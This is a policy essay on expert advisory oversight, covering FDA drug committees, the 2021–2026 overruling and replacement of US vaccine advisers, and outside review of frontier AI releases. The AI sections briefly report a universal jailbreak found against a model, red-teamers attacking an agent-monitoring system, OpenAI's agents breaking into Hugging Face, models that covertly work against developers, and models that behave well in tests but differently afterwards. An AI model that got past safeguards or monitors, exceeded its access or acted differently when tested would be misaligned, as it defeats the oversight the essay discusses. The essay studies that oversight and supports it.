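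In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's chief drug regulator, said he was considering ending advisory committee meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said, arguing that they repeated the agency's own review and took a tremendous amount of work. He seemed to back away from this in a later interview and resigned in November. Even so, BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies described the phase-out as an FDA decision. The agency held no meetings on drug applications between July 2025 and the end of April 2026.

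Jefferies also calculated that the FDA went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025 (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a change, because at the earlier rate, three or more disagreements would occur by chance in about one in twelve years with seven votes.

Tidmarsh wanted committees to discuss how to evaluate a type of drug, such as which outcomes a Duchenne trial should measure, according to POZ. The April 2026 meeting on AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant gives his idea some support. The committee voted 6–3 against the drug after members repeatedly asked whether it extended survival, which its trial was not large enough to show. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that Harpreet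 Singh, a former FDA official who attended, thought a more conceptual discussion of the trial's design would have been better. A company can act on design advice it gets before the trial starts. A general discussion produces no recorded vote on a particular drug, but the FDA could hold both kinds of meeting.

In the summer of 2025 the agency also tried hand-picked "expert panels", including one on antidepressants in pregnancy and another on menopause and hormone treatment. Medical experts criticised both as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace, "It seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion." An agency that can choose panelists for their opinions has no need to overrule them, and the public learns very little when the agency and the panel agree.

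Formal committees can have the same problem. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids), despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had wanted this outcome. The week before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the FDA follows the committee's vote, researchers will count it as a case of the agency respecting independent advice.

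Meetings on individual drugs became more common again after Commissioner Marty Makary and Prasad, by then head of the biologics centre, left in spring 2026. But BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* reported that the committee due to review Replimune's drug had only four standing members, and that the FDA could wait until two days before the meeting to name the rest. Peter Pitts, who once oversaw the committees at the FDA, warned that the agency could fill every seat without finding the right people. At the end of September, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide search for members and called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work.

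Daval and his co-authors want the FDA to publish specific criteria for referring a drug, so that outsiders can check each decision against them. Criteria such as "substantial uncertainty" would leave officials with nearly as much discretion as they have now. A firmer rule would require a meeting whenever the agency's own reviewers formally disagreed about approval, or whenever a majority of a committee's standing members asked for one. Members could request meetings only about applications they knew of, but companies often announce their applications to investors.

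## How US vaccine advisers were overruled and replaced from 2021 on

An official who doesn't want a committee's advice can reject it or avoid asking for it, as the FDA has done with drugs, and some officials can also replace the advisers. US health officials have done all three with vaccines. In September 2021 the CDC director rejected one vote by the agency's vaccine committee. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., changed vaccine policy without consulting that committee, and two weeks later he dismissed all 17 members.

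### Two committees with different jobs

The Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) advises the FDA on whether to license a vaccine. It voted on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should receive a vaccine. Its work groups study the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the CDC director then adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation.

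ACIP's advice has unusually strong legal effects once the director adopts it. Most private insurers must then cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must also cover it, and veterans' benefits follow the same schedule. ACIP also draws up the list of vaccines that a federal programme buys for poorer children. In some states, pharmacists can't give a vaccine that ACIP hasn't recommended, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

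Patients may have to pay for a new vaccine when only one of the two committees is working, as happened with Moderna's new flu vaccine. VRBPAC was due to consider it on 18 June 2026, and the FDA approved it on 5 August for people aged 50 and over, but ACIP couldn't meet and so made no recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) reports that Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, got the vaccine on his doctor's advice and had to pay $40. Many insurers don't have to cover a newly recommended vaccine until the start of a later plan year. A recommendation in December 2026 could require coverage from January 2028, but one made a month later might not take effect until January 2029. Insurers can choose to pay sooner, and Covid-19 vaccines have a separate 15-day deadline.

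ACIP also decides how firmly doctors should recommend a vaccine. Under a routine recommendation, doctors vaccinate everyone in the age group by default unless there is a medical reason not to. Under "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and doctor and patient decide together. In its *Request for Information* (2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public whether these categories were adequate. Insurers generally have to cover vaccines in both categories, but doctors must spend more time discussing those under shared decision-making.

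### The September 2021 booster votes

On 17 September 2021 VRBPAC voted 16–2 against Pfizer's request to offer a Covid-19 booster to everyone aged 16 and over. Members wanted more evidence that healthy young people needed a third dose, and some worried about rare cases of heart inflammation in young men. The committee then voted 18–0 to support boosters for people aged 65 and over and those at high risk of severe disease. In an informal poll, members also supported including health workers and others whose jobs exposed them to the virus. The FDA authorised boosters for all these groups on 22 September.

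ACIP voted the next day on which of them should actually get one.

| Group | ACIP's vote | CDC director's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over, or living in long-term care | 15–0 in favour | Accepted |
| Aged 50–64 with certain medical conditions | 13–2 in favour | Accepted |
| Aged 18–49 with such conditions, after weighing individual benefits and risks | 9–6 in favour | Accepted |
| Aged 18–64 and at high risk of exposure through work or an institution | 9–6 against | Recommended that they could have one |

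The director, Rochelle Walensky, announced her decision in the early hours of 24 September. She said that officials had to act on imperfect data in a pandemic, and that including these workers brought the CDC into line with the FDA. Later that day she called the question "a scientific close call" and denied that she had overruled the committee, although she plainly had on the fourth question.

ACIP members who voted no thought the category was so loose that almost any adult could claim to qualify. They also pointed out that two doses still protected younger people well against severe illness. Other critics thought the decision looked political. In August the White House had announced that boosters for all adults would begin in the week of 20 September, before either committee had considered them. Two senior FDA vaccine officials who were about to leave the agency had just argued in *The Lancet*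 that the general population didn't yet need boosters.

The White House's announcement was probably a worse mistake than Walensky's decision, because it pressured both committees to agree to a plan the president had already made public. Her decision was defensible because ACIP's vote was close, the FDA and its advisers had taken the same position she did, and she gave her reasons within hours. In November the FDA authorised boosters for all adults and ACIP supported them 11–0. Members had new data by then, so this vote doesn't prove that she had been right in September. The committee kept working after she overruled it, and the members who had disagreed with her kept their seats.

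### Policy changes without committee votes

In early 2025 the FDA cancelled the meeting at which VRBPAC normally helps choose the strains for the next winter's flu vaccine, and chose them without the committee. In May the agency's leaders announced in a medical journal that they would generally want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. They hadn't put this policy to the committee first.

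On 27 May Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. The government doesn't dispute that he acted without consulting ACIP. The CDC followed only part of the order. It dropped the recommendation for pregnant women but moved healthy children to shared decision-making instead of removing the vaccine from their schedule.

### The dismissal of all 17 members

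Kennedy dismissed all the members of ACIP on 9 June 2025. In the *Wall Street Journal*, he argued that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. His department added that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, so without dismissals the new administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. Siri, a lawyer who supports the dismissals, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members cared almost entirely about promoting vaccines and very little about safety, and that the new committee was at least a move toward balance.

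The dismissed members replied together in *JAMA* a week later. They said the government had already screened them for conflicts of interest, and that removing everyone at once had stripped the committee of the experience it needed to do its work. They thought the department had not clearly explained its decisions, and that those decisions could make vaccines harder to get and expose families to preventable diseases.

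The members are more convincing about conflicts of interest, since the rates measured on their committee had been falling for years and were low by 2025. Kennedy's complaint about rubber-stamping is harder to judge. A committee that nearly always votes yes might be too compliant, or it might see mostly good vaccines because the FDA has already rejected the bad ones. He could have tested this by asking outside scientists to re-examine a sample of past votes. His complaint about timing is partly fair, because a new government shouldn't have to wait three years to influence a committee. But staggered terms exist to stop any one administration from choosing every adviser, and they would have let him appoint several members each year.

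### How Kennedy chose the new members

ACIP appointments used to take about two years. The CDC sought candidates through medical organisations and universities, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the applicants. In 2025 Kennedy named eight new members two days after dismissing the previous members. He added more in September 2025 and in January and February 2026. The department published no call for nominations before the first three rounds. In August 2025 it removed medical societies from the committee's work groups, calling them "special interest groups".

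*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) is a Boston federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups. The judge found that at most six of the committee's 15 members as of March 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. That count includes the two newest members, whom he assumed to be qualified. Six others, including a psychiatrist and an emergency doctor, seemed to have no relevant expertise. The remaining three had some relevant experience, but not enough for him to call it expertise.

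Murphy may have underestimated the committee's members, because the government gave him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website. He acknowledged that better evidence might exist. Siri complains that government lawyers could have filed full CVs but didn't.

### What the new committee decided

The plaintiffs challenged three of the new committee's votes, all of which the CDC had put into effect.

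- In June 2025 it recommended against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September it moved Covid-19 vaccination from routine to shared decision-making.
- In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decision when the mother has tested negative for the virus. This includes the dose that babies used to receive routinely at birth.

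The CDC director could have rejected any of these recommendations, as Walensky had done in 2021. But Susan Monarez, who became director in July 2025, lost her job within a month. She told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she commit in advance to approving whatever ACIP recommended. Kennedy denied it. If her account is right, he had taken control of both the committee and the official who was supposed to check it.

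Even the new committee was left out of the largest change. On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, the acting director, cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. He acted after President Trump ordered a comparison with other countries' schedules, and relied on advice from the heads of the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and the Medicare and Medicaid agency. ACIP had voted on only a few of the changes.

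### The court order of March 2026

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, all the votes the new committee had taken, and the appointments of 13 of its 15 members. The plaintiffs had filed their lawsuit too early to challenge the other two appointments. The order was preliminary, based on his view that the plaintiffs would probably win.

He gave two main reasons. First, Congress had written ACIP into the laws on insurance and vaccine purchasing, so the CDC couldn't change the schedule without considering the committee's advice. Second, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and for the work the committee does. ACIP probably didn't meet that requirement, because most of its members lacked vaccine expertise and they had been chosen without the usual search.

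The judge's order did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. It also left Kennedy's May 2025 order in place because the judge doubted that he could review it. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) incorrectly announced that the ruling had overturned Kennedy's order.

The plaintiffs wanted the judge to forbid the committee to meet. The government wanted him to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore balance. He rejected the government's proposal because he would then have been choosing the committee himself. He instead suspended 13 members as a group, finding that the selection process had tainted all of them. By his own count, he had not faulted the experience of four of the 13. The suspensions left two members, too few for a quorum.

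The suspension covered every vote, including some that nobody had challenged. According to UA.News, in one of these the advisers recommended new protection against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can be dangerous for babies and older people. Insurers still seem to be paying for it.

### The appeal and the empty committee

The government appealed on 29 April (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Notice of Appeal*, 2026). It challenged only the suspension of the 13 members, so the January schedule and the committee's votes stay suspended whatever the appeals court decides.

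Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the government that appointing someone to an advisory committee changes nobody's legal rights. A recommendation has no force until the CDC director adopts it, so in their view doctors and patients can challenge only that later decision. They also warned that the ruling would let judges vet advisers across the government.

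Under the government's theory, a court could strike down a policy based on an unbalanced committee's advice only after the policy had taken effect. The judge suspended the hepatitis B vote, for example, more than three months after the committee met, and many babies were born in the meantime. But the government is right that his order set no clear standard for a balanced committee. An official trying to comply couldn't tell whether 10 vaccine experts out of 15 would be enough.

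At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeals judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that suspending the members protected public health.

Kennedy could have started again with a proper search at any time, according to experts who spoke to The Guardian and to Siri, who is on the other side of the dispute. But the government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the judges that any new committee would go "right back in court", according to tdefender in *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*. This is a poor reason for waiting seven months, since a committee of recognised vaccine experts chosen through an open call would have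 been much easier to defend.

The department finally published a call for nominations on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 31 December. Demasi (2026) notes in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* that the call doesn't specify whether the suspended members will return. The appeal was still pending in mid-November. ACIP has not met since December 2025, and its next meeting is on 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. That leaves eight weeks after the nomination deadline to choose members and check their conflicts of interest, which used to take two years.

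### How states, insurers and doctors responded

Medical societies began publishing their own recommendations. The AAP released a childhood schedule in August 2025, and Kennedy warned the same day that doctors whose advice differed from the CDC's might lose legal protection if a vaccine injured someone. Osaroejii wrote in an opinion piece, *2026 vaccine recommendations came from doctors, not the CDC*, that by autumn 2026 the season's vaccine advice was coming from doctors' groups.

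Several states stopped relying on the CDC. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states formed a similar one. Some states wrote earlier schedules into their own rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.’s Changes to Vaccine Schedule, Advisers Paused by Judge*. The attorneys general of 14 states sued over the federal changes in February 2026, and New York joined them shortly before the October hearing.

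AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, also promised in September 2025 that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine that was recommended at the start of that month. The promise protected patients from the new committee's decisions, but it couldn't help people like Kroening, whose vaccine reached the market later.

These arrangements kept many vaccines available, which is a good argument for having more than one source of expert advice. But a family's access now depends more on where it lives and who insures it, and parents who move to another state may get different advice about the same child.

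### Which legal protections worked

| Protection | What it was supposed to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of up to four years | Replace members gradually | Kennedy dismissed all 17 at once, and the court didn't reinstate them |
| ACIP's charter | Require expertise in vaccines or immunisation | At least nine new members probably lacked it, in the judge's view |
| Membership balance plan | Require a broad search for candidates | The department didn't follow it |
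| Balance requirement in the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Prevent a one-sided or unsuitable committee | The judge suspended 13 members, nine months after the first appointments; the government has appealed |
| Laws that name ACIP | Make the CDC consult it before changing the schedule | The judge suspended the January schedule, and the government didn't appeal |

The terms of office gave members almost no protection because no law prevented the secretary from ending those terms early. Later in June 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* that the secretary could also dismiss at will the members of another health panel, which decides which preventive services insurers must cover.

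The charter and the balance plan have a different weakness: the department they restrain can rewrite them. It revised ACIP's charter in December 2025, and CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about a new version. The department also revised the National Vaccine Advisory Committee's charter to urge members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination such as a healthy lifestyle, according to CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee*. The federal rule requiring committees to have a balance plan also ended in December 2025.

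The laws that name ACIP proved the strongest protection because only Congress can change them. But they protect the committee's role, not its members, so a secretary can replace every member and still comply by consulting the new ones.

Whole committees have also been replaced before. In 2021 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed the members of two scientific committees, and a court rejected a challenge from some of them. Malone and Malone (2026), in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, cite this as a precedent for Kennedy's decision. Robert Malone is one of the 13 suspended members, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the precedent is real. One important difference is that the agency invited public nominations before it appointed successors, and the dismissed members could apply.

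### Rejecting advice and replacing the advisers

Walensky's decision applied to one group of people and one vaccine. Anyone could compare her reasons with the committee's discussion, and if she was wrong, she or her successor could reverse the decision in a day. Kennedy's dismissals affected every vaccine the committee later considered. When the CDC then accepted the new members' advice, the public couldn't tell whether the evidence had persuaded the members or Kennedy had picked them because they already agreed with him.

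Replacement is also much harder to undo. The court could suspend the new members within months, but it couldn't recreate a working committee. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine law expert quoted by UA.News, thinks the committee may never work as it did before without major changes, because so many people have lost confidence in its independence.

Congress could prevent a repeat by limiting how many members a secretary may replace in a year, not counting those removed for misconduct, and by keeping each member in office until a successor is ready to serve. With a limit of five a year on a committee of 17, a new secretary could appoint a majority within two years. This would answer Kennedy's complaint about having to wait until 2028, and the committee would keep enough members to meet. But replacing the majority of a committee that really had been captured by industry would take just as long. Meanwhile,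 the secretary could still ask the CDC director to reject its advice and explain why in public.

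## What outside review of AI releases exists now

The vaccine committee's strongest protection was a set of laws that named it. Most outside reviewers of AI models have no such legal protection. They work under agreements with the developer, which usually chooses them and could decline to renew the agreements. OpenAI has a committee that can delay a release, but its members are OpenAI directors.

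### Committees inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has more power than a data safety monitoring board. Along with OpenAI's full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024). Its chair at the time was Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. The other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and it receives reports on how models behave after release.

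The committee's sources of information are weaker than its powers. The heart trial's board got its tables from a statistician who didn't work for the company, while the committee relies largely on OpenAI's leaders. It also talks to the safety and security teams, but they work for OpenAI too. The announcement doesn't require the committee to publish its recommendations, so outsiders may never learn if it recommends a delay.

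Directors normally have to consider a company's profits, but OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security. It agreed to this when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to become a public benefit corporation. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important of 20 concessions. The commitment gives directors a legal reason to hold back a profitable model. But the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves it.

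Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct influence on releases. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. If they objected to a release, they would have to work through those directors, and the company might release the model before they succeeded. The trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from a mass dismissal like the vaccine committee's. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

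### How twelve safety frameworks scored on oversight

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

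The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight, audit and advisory bodies, was 20%. A developer that copied the best governance practice found at any of the twelve developers would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest in any part of the assessment, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of measuring AI risk don't exist yet.

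Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% and three others scored 25%. The researchers could not tell who makes the final decision, or has a veto, on steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score poorly. The scoring is also partly subjective, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the assessment. Still, strict scoring is unlikely to explain the zeros on internal audit. The assessment predates the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI brought into their companies in late 2026.

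### Evaluators who work by agreement

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims. In 2026 it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR is unusually well funded for a small nonprofit, and reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

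METR reviews Anthropic's own risk reports later in the process, and published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November. A monitoring board that took two months to comment would be of little use to patients, but a general report on a company's risks is less urgent than a decision about one model. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

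The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does depend on them for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary.

When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe. OpenAI did say that outside testers had confirmed the fix, but they were working in OpenAI's own testing campaign.

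### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

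Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access to its internal systems. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

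Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have given up some of the control it wanted.

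Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. An evaluator at the lowest level studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to keep some details about these weapons secret, but the power to block the whole review goes much further than redacting those details. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

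The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the FDA's draft guidance, a sponsor should not put someone with such ties on a monitoring board. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which seems better as long as donors are willing to pay.

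### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough |
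| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these agreements. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks inside the company, starting in early December. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. They can study several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce controls its report and will disclose any access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce therefore couldn't warn the public about a danger it found in a model awaiting release.

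The Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This may be the most useful term in the agreement, because the directors who can delay a release will see evidence that executives haven't filtered.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

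Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says it doesn't have it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't approved, and that no assessor can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

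These terms fall short of the promise, as the critics say, but they still allow more than most outside testers have had. METR and another nonprofit, for example, had six days on site to investigate the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

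Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety in October. Two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason to keep quiet. A monitoring board depends less on candid staff because it gets the trial's results directly.

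### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard doesn't cover recent employment at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a developer offering an evaluator a much better-paid job halfway through an assessment, when the evaluator already fears that the company won't invite him back if he criticises it.

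Evaluators' fear of losing access is probably a harder problem than job offers or fees. They can refuse a job or a fee, but they can't assess a frontier model without the developer's permission. Monitoring board members who want to serve again have a similar reason to please the sponsor, but they can work for many other companies. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could address job offers but not the fear of losing access.

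### Orders, accords and state laws

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary testing, provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. That is enough time for an exercise like the one METR described in October, in which two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. It is too short for Transluce's six-week pilot or Apollo's four months. The order doesn't authorise licensing, so the developer can still release the model if testers find a problem.

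In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments may well satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier, more demanding promise.

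State legislators have tried to write outside audits or certification into law with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment could make auditors easier to hold accountable, but neither certification nor enrolment would give a reviewer the power to delay a particular model.

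California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague framework is harder to violate, the law could discourage developers from making the specific promises that outsiders most need. It would work better if it also required every framework to include basic oversight measures, such as naming a person who can stop a release.

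### AI reviewers beside the two medical bodies

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | What they see, and when | Can they delay or stop it? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring board (DSMB) | Sponsor | Unblinded results, during the trial | No, they advise the sponsor | Usually nothing until the trial ends |
| FDA advisory committee | FDA | Finished results and both sides' analyses, before approval | No, they advise the FDA | The discussion and each member's vote |
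| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI, from its own directors | Briefings on safety tests for major releases | Yes, with the full board | No commitment to publish |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | No set review of each release | Only through the directors they appoint | No set report on releases |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR raises its own funds | Most internal systems, continuously | No | Findings, with narrow redactions |
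| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chooses; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, records and staff, for a fixed period | No | Reports, after redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that developers share, often before release | No | Some test results |
| US testing under Order 14409 | US government | Models that developers share, up to 30 days before release | No | No set public report |

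## Which features carry over to AI, and which do not

Monitoring boards and FDA advisory committees cannot stop a release, and almost none of today's AI reviewers can either. The medical bodies still have influence, largely because a trial compares similar groups of patients, a drug stays the same after approval, and the FDA can act when a company won't. Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions, so a developer that copied the medical bodies exactly would get a much weaker reviewer.

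### How a frontier model differs from a drug

According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the FDA's system depends on regulators being able to identify the product and the company, see that a test took place, and know most of what might go wrong. Drug reviewers, for example, know to look for liver damage and can estimate its probability from a large sample of patients.

The heart trial's board could link the extra strokes to the tablet because a similar group on placebo had half as many. Most of the harms people fear from AI have no such control group. If hospitals reported 40 serious cyberattacks in the three months before a release and 60 in the three months after, the new model might have caused the increase, but so might a rival model or a new criminal gang. A developer can randomly give some users the new model and others the old one, then compare how often each group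 gets dangerous advice, but it can't observe how many attacks would have happened without the release.

A trial also has an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the treatment worked. FDA staff and the drug's maker agree on it, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a draft report from the AI Now Institute. Sometimes they accept a surrogate, such as a shrinking tumour, that appears sooner than the outcome patients care about. Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities resemble surrogates, but nobody has established how well the scores predict harm. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to drug-style approval for AI.

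Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At ten million uses a day, that rate would produce 10,000 failures a day. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, a problem that drugs do not pose.

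Developers and customers also keep changing a model after a review by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding and have the finding lapse when any condition no longer holds.

The heart patients agreed to take part, and those who risked a stroke were also the ones who might live longer. But someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, so a reviewer who weighed benefits and risks only for users would leave out many of the people in danger.

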